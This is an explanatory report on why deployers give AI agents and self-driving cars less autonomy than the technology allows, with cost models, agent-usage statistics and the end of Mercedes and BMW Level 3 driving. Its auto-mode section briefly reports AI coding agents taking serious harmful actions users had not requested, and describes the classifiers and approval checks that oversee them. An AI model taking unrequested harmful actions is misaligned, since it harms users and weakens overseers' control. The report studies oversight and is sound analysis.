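# When organizations give machines less autonomy than the technology allows

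## What counts as choosing less autonomy

Some organizations that use automated systems choose to let them do less without a person than the law and the technology would permit. In May 2025, for example, the self-driving truck developer Aurora Innovation moved a human observer into the driver's seat of trucks that it had just begun running in Texas with that seat empty. PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for this because of prototype parts in the vehicle. Aurora agreed, although its chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025) that the truck did not need the observer to run safely.

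Autonomy is how much a system may decide and do before a person must approve or can step in. The deployer is the organization that puts the system to work and sets its autonomy. The developer is the organization that built it, and one company can be both, as Aurora is. A restraint is a cost or refusal that leads a deployer to grant less autonomy than law and technology allow. It can come from liability for harm, insurers, auditors, or customers and partners such as PACCAR.

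### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe the person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on the American military's use of AI, gives the general meanings: a human in the loop takes a direct part in the process, a human on the loop oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself, and a human off the loop, or out of it, is absent.

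Deployers can usefully distinguish levels of autonomy by what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose software prepares payments to suppliers. With a human in the loop, each payment waits for a clerk's approval, so payments stop while the clerk is at lunch. With a human on the loop, payments go out unless the clerk, who is watching, halts them, so they continue during lunch. With the human out of the loop, nobody can halt a payment, though someone may read the records later.

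Real arrangements do not always fit one of these descriptions. Urmson wrote that Aurora's observer would not operate the vehicle, while Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed. The observer is nearly out of the loop by Urmson's description but on the loop by Insurance Journal's.

The phrase "human in the loop" also covers very different amounts of work. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They answer that it may depend on which actions require the approval. (An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments.)

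### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they call that extent a "deliberate design decision". A capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and even a weak agent can have a lot when its task is narrow and simple. Their framework has five levels, which are named after the role left to the user and do not correspond to the better-known levels of driving automation.

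| Level and user's role | Division of work | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request | Starting or approving each action |
| 2, collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Taking over the agent's work at any point |
| 3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Giving feedback and requesting changes |
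| 4, approver | The agent works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Approving or rejecting those actions |
| 5, observer | The agent does everything | Reading activity logs and using an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues give an example in which the agent's level of autonomy changes but its model, tools and ability stay the same, as does the request. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user searches the web and reads the reports, and the agent summarizes a report when the user clicks a button. As an approver, the user provides a password or an access key when the agent needs one, and later confirms the format of the report. As an observer, the user receives the finished report, including the data analysis.

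Software for building agents already treats autonomy as a setting. Cihon and colleagues examined AutoGen, an open-source framework in which each agent has a parameter for human input. "Always" makes the agent seek input after every step, "terminate" lets it continue until it receives a command to stop, and "never" means it does not wait for a person. Three researchers scored the code of ten applications built on AutoGen and put seven in the category where agents never consult the user. In two of the applications, one sub-agent consulted a human but the sub-agents that executed the work did not, so the presence of a person somewhere in the system was a poor guide to how autonomously the work was done.

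Autonomy also differs from the range of things a system can touch, which Feng and colleagues call agency. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has little agency and much autonomy. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) makes the same distinction in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organizations that deploy agents. IMDA calls the range of permitted actions the "action-space" and condenses the Knight levels into four degrees of human involvement. A deployer can therefore restrict an agent by removing its access to the payment system or by requiring a clerk to approve each payment, but only the approval requirement lowers its autonomy.

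Not everyone separates autonomy from capability this clearly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts Feng and colleagues with Morris and colleagues (2023), whose levels of autonomy rise with levels of general capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy. Even the test that Feng and colleagues propose depends on capability. Evaluators would have an agent attempt a task alone, add help from a user until it reached a set score, and assign a level based on the least help it needed. This test finds the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can do the task, which may not be the level people allow it in practice.

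Most of the disagreement goes away if capability is treated as a limit and autonomy as a choice within it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe such a scheme at ExxonMobil, where they all work. Reviewers first grade what a system can do, from C1 to C5, and this grade limits how much autonomy the company may permit. They then choose a permitted level, from A1 to A5, based on the possible damage, whether it can be undone, and who is accountable for it.

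The company applied the scheme to two working systems and set each system's autonomy one level below what it could handle. One is a group of agents that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues judged it able to pursue a goal without supervision, but a person approves its consequential repairs because filling in missing data unsupervised could corrupt downstream systems. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

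### Four tests for a real choice

A case counts as choosing less autonomy when the system worked at a higher level of autonomy, the law allowed that level, the deployer chose a lower one, and the reason is on record. Each requirement rules out a different rival explanation.

Requiring that the system worked at the higher level of autonomy rules out the simplest explanation for choosing less, that the machine was not good enough. A successful demonstration is not sufficient evidence that it worked. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks from regulated finance on four families of AI models in three set-ups, making 72 configurations. Of these, 57 produced at least one fully correct run, which is what a steering committee would see in a demonstration. Only 32 met a production standard, which required 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, the same answer each time,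 citations that exist, and confidence figures that help separate right answers from wrong ones. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so the gap between demonstration and production is probably wider in practice.

The test requires that the technology has operated at the higher level, in service or in a realistic trial, but not that it has been proven safe, which would be much harder. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calculates that about 2,995 independent cases without an error are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below one in a thousand. Aurora's 6,000 driverless miles show that its trucks ran at the higher level, but they are weak evidence about rare crashes.

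The legal test excludes cases where the law forbids more autonomy. If a statute requires a licensed person to sign a document, the organization that employs the signer has not chosen to limit the machine's autonomy. Liability rules are different, because an organization that must pay for accidents can still choose to run the system without human involvement and accept the risk. Where a regulator has said nothing, it can be hard to tell whether the law allows more autonomy, and those cases are graded "unclear".

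An organization that deploys a machine can choose less autonomy only if a more autonomous option was available. A hospital or bank that bought the only product on the market did not choose less autonomy just because that product had an approval button. The developer may have made that choice instead, if it had a more autonomous version and withheld it. A carmaker that uses software to set how much its cars may do on the road is both developer and deployer, so its decisions can count.

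The last test is that the reason must appear in something produced by the deployer or the party restraining it, such as a public statement, a contract, policy wording or testimony. Outsiders often attribute a company's caution to fear of lawsuits, and they may be right, but it is possible to find a plausible motive for almost any decision. A recorded reason can still be incomplete or self-serving. Urmson had an interest in attributing the observer to a partner's request rather than to doubts about Aurora's technology, and the record shows only what the company was willing to say.

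Aurora's decision passes all four tests. The ExxonMobil systems nearly do. The company plainly chose the lower level of autonomy, and its reasons are recorded in unusual detail, but Zheng and colleagues assessed what the systems could do and do not report running them at the higher level. The limits were also partly technical, since the designers kept the agents' chains of reasoning to three or four steps because language models become less reliable over longer ones. The company was worried about harm to its own data, wells and staff, and no insurer or customer made any demands.

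### When review pays

A restraint works by changing what a deployer pays, so it helps to write the payments down. Take one case that a system handles, such as one invoice or one scan. If the system acts alone, the deployer bears the expected cost of errors, plus any extra audit work and any business it loses because nobody checked. If a person reviews the case first, the deployer bears the cost of the errors that remain, plus the reviewer's time and the delay. Review is cheaper when

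(e_a − e_r)·L + A + R > c + d

This is the review condition. All its terms are averages per case, except L, which is per error.

| Term | Meaning | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| e_a and e_r | Error rates without and with review | The quality of the system and of the reviewer |
| L | Loss per error that the deployer itself bears | Liability raises it. Insurance lowers it, and an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy, raises it again |
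| A | Extra audit cost of running unreviewed | Auditors and the approval rules they enforce |
| R | Revenue lost because others refuse unreviewed work | Customers and partners |
| c | Cost of review | Reviewers' pay and the share of output they must check |
| d | Cost of delay | How quickly the value of acting decays |

L and R are easy to confuse because an error can also drive customers away. L includes the sales a deployer loses after an error. R covers the sales it loses because no person reviewed the work, whether or not anything went wrong.

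The core of the inequality comes from the standard cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work from 1977. In that model, a firm sends an answer for review when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. If the chance is 30%, review makes sense when it costs 20% of the loss but not when it costs 40%. Lonkar's version allows for a reviewer who misses some faults. Review has the lower expected loss when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the system is right and r is the error rate left after review. With e_a = 1 − q and e_r = r, this becomes (e_a − e_r)·L > c. Lonkar notes that a working model may also have to account for queueing delay, which is the d above. A and R account for the auditors, customers and partners.

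In an invented example, a company handles 10,000 cases a year and can have a person review each one for $2. Review cuts the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, and A, R and d are all zero. Review costs $20,000 a year and prevents 40 errors, so it breaks even when an error costs the company $500. At $300 per error, review prevents $12,000 in losses, which is less than it costs, so the company should let the system run alone. At $1,000 per error, it prevents $40,000 in losses, twice its cost.

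Small changes to these invented figures change the answer considerably. If an error costs $300 and the auditors need an extra $10,000 a year ($1 per case) to examine a process that nobody reviews, review becomes worthwhile, because it avoids $22,000 of cost for its $20,000. If instead the system improves until it errs in 0.15% of cases, while 0.1% still contain errors after review, then review prevents only five errors a year and the break-even loss rises from $500 to $4,000. Better technology thus weakens a restraint that works through L, but it does not by itself change A or R, which the deployer pays even in a year without errors.

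Making a tool easier to check has the opposite effect. Review costs less, which can keep a person involved for longer. Ahuja found that people must check all the output of a tool that states no confidence, because they have no basis for skipping any of it. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share they had to check fell to 49%, and undetected errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. If the invented company could review 49% of its cases and still catch the same 40 errors, the break-even loss would fall to $245 per error, so review would save money if each error cost $300.

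A deployer need not apply the condition to its whole workload at once. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that when the number of reviews is limited, the lowest-cost policy uses them on the cases with the largest expected saving and stops when the saving reaches zero. Approval limits follow roughly this logic. In one of IMDA's degrees of human involvement, a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The paper also warns, regarding e_r, that handing cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on those cases. Where the reviewer is no better, the first term of the condition is zero or negative, and only A or R can justify the cost of review.

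### Whose losses count

L is the deployer's own loss, which may be much smaller than the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives one reason. A party with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 exactly as it would treat one that makes it liable for $30,000, since it cannot pay more. Such parties take too little care and, as Shavell (2005) restates the result, engage too often in the harmful activity. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) adds that some injurers are never taken to court.

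Harm to outsiders counts in the condition only to the extent that the deployer must pay for it, in damages, fines or lost business. Suppose each error at the invented company does $1,000 of harm to a customer, and customers recover their losses in three cases out of ten. The company's L is then $300. Review would prevent $40,000 of harm for $20,000 but save the company only $12,000, so the company lets the system run alone.

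The law can also push L above what the simple condition suggests. The condition uses the same L for an error whether or not a person reviewed the case, but Shavell explains that under a negligence rule, a party that took due care owes nothing. If courts accepted human review as due care, the company would pay for all 50 errors without review and for none with it. Review would then break even at $400 per error instead of $500. Above $400, it would save the company money even if the reviewer never caught a mistake.

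## How much autonomy AI agents are actually given

No one has published statistics on how often people review AI agents' work across companies. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which proposes a way to collect them, distinguishes five outcomes: the agent finishes without review, a person reviews and accepts the work, a person overrides it, the agent hands the task to a person by design, or someone abandons the task midway. For now, the best evidence comes from AI developers, who can see how customers use their products, and from engineers who have described the agents they build.

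### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed usage study is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It uses two sets of data. The first comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Because Anthropic runs this product itself, it could follow whole sessions and time each turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls on the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. The API data cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not reliably link one call to the next, so it judged each action separately.

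| Measure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Claude Code | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | Claude Code | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% for users with about 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users |
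| Tool calls with some human involvement | Public API | 73% |
| Tool calls with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions | Public API | 80% |
| Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer | Public API | 0.8% |

Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. With experience, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions however they supervised.

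On the API, human involvement also fell as tasks got harder. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of them. Claude also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation in only 11%.

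The 73% figure counts any sign of a person's involvement, which is much broader than approval before an action takes effect. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's researchers checked some of these classifications by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. But the figure may also miss reviews that customers do later, in software that Anthropic cannot see. The sample gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

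Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a classifier to attribute each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, with about 5 for novices and 12 for experts, so the people who knew most about a task also let the agent do the most between prompts.

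### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from its February data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang", but the evidence it gave doesn't fully support this. If the conclusion is right, something other than ability limits the models' autonomy, possibly including liability or audit.

Anthropic's main evidence was that the longest turns lengthened smoothly. Better models alone should have produced a jump at each release, so Anthropic inferred that users were gradually trusting models that could already do more. But Anthropic also listed product improvements among the likely causes, and those are improvements in technology too. A jump would also look gradual if users took several weeks to move to a new model. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled in about a month,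 which suggests that a change in who uses the tool can affect this measure even if trust stays the same.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The review condition predicts fewer interventions when a system's error rate falls, whether or not the system has unused ability. These results show autonomy rising along with capability, but provide little evidence about whether there is a gap between them.

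METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR measures how long a task would take a person and Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in half an hour, so some of those 42-minute turns may have included work that would take a person more than five hours.

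A 50% success rate is also a poor standard for deciding that a system can work unsupervised. Suppose an agent fails half the time, a reviewer cuts the failure rate to 5%, and there are no costs from audit, lost customers or delay. Review then saves money whenever an error costs more than about 2.2 times as much as the review. Most companies would want a person to check such work, and doing so would not sacrifice any autonomy they could profitably use.

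Some users who seemed to withhold autonomy may simply never have opened the settings. When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes that default as purposefully conservative, with a request for approval before every file change and shell command. The developer chose this default, so it is little evidence of what a deployer would have decided.

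Comparisons that hold the model constant are better evidence that agents get less autonomy than the technology allows. In its June 2026 report on the economic use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated how much each conversation left to the model's judgment, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored an average of 0.37 points higher than conversations in the company's chat and Cowork products, and 0.26 points higher when both ran on the Sonnet model. Among conversations that produced a blog post or article, the median took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

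*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares how OpenAI's staff and outside users use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of the staff who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point. At other organizations, 67.4% of users never ran more than one at a time. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined use, people with the same model would use it in similar ways.

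OpenAI's staff, however, are unusual because they know the models well, face no limits on how much they use them, and often do work close to the systems being developed. Running many agents also does not mean leaving them unsupervised, since a person could in principle approve every step each one takes. To explain why OpenAI's staff differ from other users, Johnston and colleagues point to access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and whether review processes are available. An overhang in coding is therefore likely, although running times cannot measure its size. Most of these explanations concern organizations that have not yet learned to use agents, and only the lack of a review process comes close to a restraint.

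### Why builders stop their agents after a few steps

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents by asking the people who build them. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and then at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. They based their main survey results on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so individual figures rest on even fewer answers.

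In the best-known result, based on 60 answers, 68% of deployed agents run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that handles insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and works freely only within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore without such a structure, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests.

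The paper also reports that 74% of teams rely on human evaluation, based on 31 answers. This figure covers how teams check whether an agent's output is correct, during development as well as in use. It does not mean that a person approves 74% of what agents do.

Teams told interviewers that they limited the number of steps because of the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agents' plans, and delay. The survey also asked builders to rank the challenges they faced, and 29 answered for deployed systems. Of these, 38% ranked core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, and 17% ranked compliance and user trust first. Only one respondent (3%) put transparency and governance first, which includes working out who is liable for an agent's decisions.

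Most of these limits do not count as restraint under the four tests for a real choice. If a company stops its agent after ten steps because the agent's plans go wrong, it does not have a working option with more autonomy. Pan and colleagues rightly call the limits deliberate, but the reason for them is still technical. They note that agents in the full set of responses, which includes prototypes and research systems, ran for more steps than the deployed ones. But those are mostly different systems, so the comparison does not show that any deployed agent would have worked with fewer stops.

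Liability may still play a part. The ranking covered difficulties in building and running agents, not reasons for limiting them. Most respondents who gave a role were technical staff, and an engineer is likely to encounter a failed test long before a question from the company's insurer. Reliability and loss are also hard to separate, because the review condition multiplies them. The same error rate may be acceptable in an internal bug report but unacceptable in a message to a customer.

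The interviews contain some evidence of this. Teams released agents to their own employees first, where mistakes had smaller consequences and colleagues could correct them. Agents that dealt with outsiders had tighter limits, including required human approval at critical steps, and Pan and colleagues attribute these limits to trust and economic consequences. In five of the 20 cases, older systems and existing security and compliance requirements limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it. Some of these limits may be restraints, but the paper keeps the companies anonymous and gives too little detail about any one of them to apply the four tests.

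Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events about agents, and they advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The figures are also old for this field, since teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3. If the step limits are low because agents are unreliable, the limits should rise as models improve.

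### Which way autonomy has moved

In coding, autonomy has increased. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold. By May it had reached 25.6%, according to Virtualization Review (2026). A model estimated the task lengths using data from users who had allowed OpenAI to train on it. The figures count requests for long tasks, whether or not the agent completed them.

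The largest change in the second half of the year was to the default that had complicated Anthropic's February study. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since August 14 new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans no longer ask the user to approve each action by default, which puts the user on the loop for most actions. An automated classifier checks every action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the session returns to manual approval.

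Customers on the Enterprise plan and the API had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for them. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for its own use of Codex, in which low-risk actions run freely inside a restricted environment, higher-risk ones stop for review, and an automated reviewer approves some requests that would otherwise go to a person.

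In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Part of that increase comes from removing approval prompts, which were themselves interruptions. Many users had loosened the old default themselves. By June, Anthropic found, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance. Users who still saw prompts approved 97% of them. As *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out, an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy in practice than the policy states.

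Anthropic also has some evidence that the higher level of autonomy worked. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the overhang claim better than any running time does, although users chose their own mode and Anthropic had an interest in the result. It also changes what the claim means, because the agent's extra autonomy came with a new automated check. In the review condition, that check lowers the error rate without human review, so a person's approval adds less.

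Outside coding, the direction is harder to establish because most of the evidence comes from surveys that asked different questions. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% of 1,754 senior leaders said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. Yet *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another survey, in which 77% of companies were reluctant to let AI act in IT operations without human approval. These answers are compatible, since a company can let an agent act alone on some tasks and hesitate over others.

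*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% said they let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% did. The question combines current practice with plans, and a 19-point drop in a month more likely reflects changed plans or a different group of respondents than companies rebuilding their systems.

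Surveys that cover reasons mostly report the same ones Pan and colleagues heard. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes research by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which most organizations still limited their agents' autonomy and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security. A survey of 1,667 executives by IBM and Oxford Economics comes closer to showing restraint. *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 75% of them said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. However, delaying action is different from deciding to grant less autonomy, and the law may have required some of the compliance work.

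Vorwerck's interviews with engineers at three companies that use auto mode show more clearly what people still choose not to delegate. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had disliked the constant approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to skip permission checks altogether. One engineer, Kai Zhou, began building an automated checker but dropped the project when auto mode arrived. He now uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews other people's code for him, he checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he does not like Claude to act for him when he communicates with other people.

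Chad Kunsman, who works on cloud systems at the payroll software company Gusto, still verifies each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and how catastrophic that would be, which is close to the review condition. He adds that "you're still responsible for what happens." These examples resemble qualifying cases, because the same companies give the same tool more autonomy elsewhere and the reasons for limiting it are on record. But they are mostly the habits of individual engineers, described in customer stories that the vendor published. Only Nuro's earlier refusal to skip permission checks had an explicitly legal reason, and it ended once an automated check was available.

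## Liability for crashes and the retreat from eyes-off driving

Responsibility for a crash starts to pass to the manufacturer at roughly the point where the driver may stop watching the road. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold cars that let drivers look away. In 2026 both dropped the feature from new versions of their flagship sedans and turned to systems that the driver must supervise. Analysts named liability as one cause, while the companies blamed weak demand and high costs.

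### How responsibility moves

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Its summary chart, which appears in Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), puts the main division between Level 2 and Level 3. A person in the driver's seat counts as driving at Level 2, even when not steering or touching the pedals, but not at Level 3.

| Level | What the person must do while the system is on | Who answers for the driving |
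|---|---|---|
| 2 | Watch the road constantly and correct the car | The driver |
| 3 | Stay awake, in the seat and ready to take over on request | The manufacturer for faults in the system; the driver for misusing it or ignoring a request |
| 4 | Nothing, within set conditions | The companies that make and run the car |

A Level 2 system can steer, brake and accelerate at the same time, but the driver has to catch its mistakes. Mercedes-Benz told the American road safety regulator that with the company's Level 2 system, the driver "remains fully responsible for all driving tasks". A driver who looks at a phone while the car drifts toward a barrier has failed to do the job, regardless of what the software did.

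At Level 3, responsibility can change hands several times in one trip. With Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system, it happens as follows:

1. The driver takes the car onto a suitable highway. The car checks its own condition, the route and the weather, and offers Drive Pilot only if everything is in order.
2. The driver switches the system on and becomes what Mercedes calls a "fallback-ready user", who may read or watch a film but may not sleep or leave the seat. A camera monitors this.
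3. When the car approaches the limits of its operating conditions, or a part fails, it signals the user to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. Mercedes designed it not to depend on the user in a sudden emergency.
4. A user who takes over is the driver again. If the user does not respond, the car comes to a controlled stop with its hazard lights on, calls for help and unlocks its doors.

Since 2017, Germany has allowed people using a Level 3 system to turn away from the traffic, as long as they can take control again. The driver can still be liable for a crash, as can the holder (the person who keeps the car) and the manufacturer, according to a Mercedes-Benz summary of German law last updated in May 2024. Drivers who cause an accident by failing to take due care are liable together with the holder. The manufacturer may be liable for damage caused by a defect, as with any ordinary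 car.

Carmakers have a harder time blaming the driver for a software error at Level 3 than at Level 2. If Level 2 software misjudges a gap, the manufacturer can argue that the driver should have corrected it. At Level 3, the driver was entitled to be reading, so the same error looks much more like a product defect. This raises L for the carmaker in the review condition.

Press coverage made Mercedes's promise about Drive Pilot sound broader than it was. According to Thatcham Research's *Mercedes-Benz to accept liability for accidents when Automated Driving System engaged*, the company would accept legal responsibility for collisions directly caused by a fault in its technology, but not when the driver had neglected the duty of care. Quick, writing for the Australian site CarExpert, reported that Mercedes would be liable for any accident caused while the system was engaged, and InsideEVs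 described the company as 100 percent responsible. Both relied on an article in the magazine *Road & Track*. The narrower version fits Mercedes's own account of German law. It also added little to the product liability Mercedes would have faced anyway.

### What Drive Pilot could do, and who bought it

Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022. Nevada approved it in January 2023 and California that June, and American sales began in December, according to *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S.* (Jones, 2024). An American subscription cost $2,500 a year, and European packages cost €5,000 to €7,000 for three years.

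For this money, customers got a system that worked in very few situations. In the United States it ran only on certain freeways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 miles per hour. It also needed another vehicle in front, readable lane markings, daylight, dry weather and a road that Mercedes had already mapped (Hawkins, 2026, *Mercedes temporarily scraps its Level 3 'eyes-off' driving feature*). This made it mostly a feature for daytime traffic jams. The German version became somewhat more useful at the end of 2024, when regulators allowed it to run at up to 95 km/h (59 mph).

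Few people bought Drive Pilot. Jones obtained California records from April 2024 that showed 65 equipped cars available for sale and one sold. Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025), a notice to dealers, covered 114 American cars from two model years. That figure gives an idea of the scale, though it is not a sales count. If all 114 cars had carried a subscription, Mercedes would have collected $285,000 a year.

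In January 2026 Mercedes confirmed that the revised S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, it had been the only system of its kind on sale in the United States. Mercedes told Hawkins that demand was middling and production costs were high. Its spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said the system's operating limits had reduced its appeal and a more useful one would follow in two or three years. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 system state by state remained difficult. heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that few customers would pay thousands of euros for such modest abilities, and that Level 3 will almost certainly not return in this generation of the car.

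Mercedes now offers MB.Drive Assist Pro in place of Drive Pilot. It is a Level 2 system that follows a navigation route through city traffic, changes lanes and stops at traffic lights. It does much more of the driving than Drive Pilot did, and in many more places, but it has less autonomy because the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

The new system is also cheaper to build, partly because the driver serves as the backup at Level 2. WardsAuto reports that turning it into a Level 3 system would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power, so that the car could keep driving safely after a failure. The review condition leaves out this cost. Before a company can remove the human reviewer, it may have to buy equipment that does the reviewer's job.

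Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*, reports that Germany's vehicle authority approved the supervised replacement only on November 20, 2026, and that Mercedes plans a general launch there in the first half of 2027. Mercedes thus gave up Level 3 on the S-Class in its home market, where it was legal, about a year before it could sell the replacement there. It evidently did not consider Drive Pilot worth keeping in the meantime.

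### BMW and Stellantis

BMW's decision followed within weeks. Its Personal Pilot L3 had been an option on the 7 Series in Germany since March 2024 and worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Unlike Drive Pilot, it could be used at night, which BMW Group (2023) advertised at its launch. It did not work in rain, in construction zones or below 3°C.

The system cost about €6,000, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, which reports that a BMW spokesperson cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. In March 2026 Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, confirmed that the company had dropped the system because demand was too low to make it profitable. BMWBlog quotes him as saying that BMW would pursue higher levels of automation once it had "business models that are feasible".

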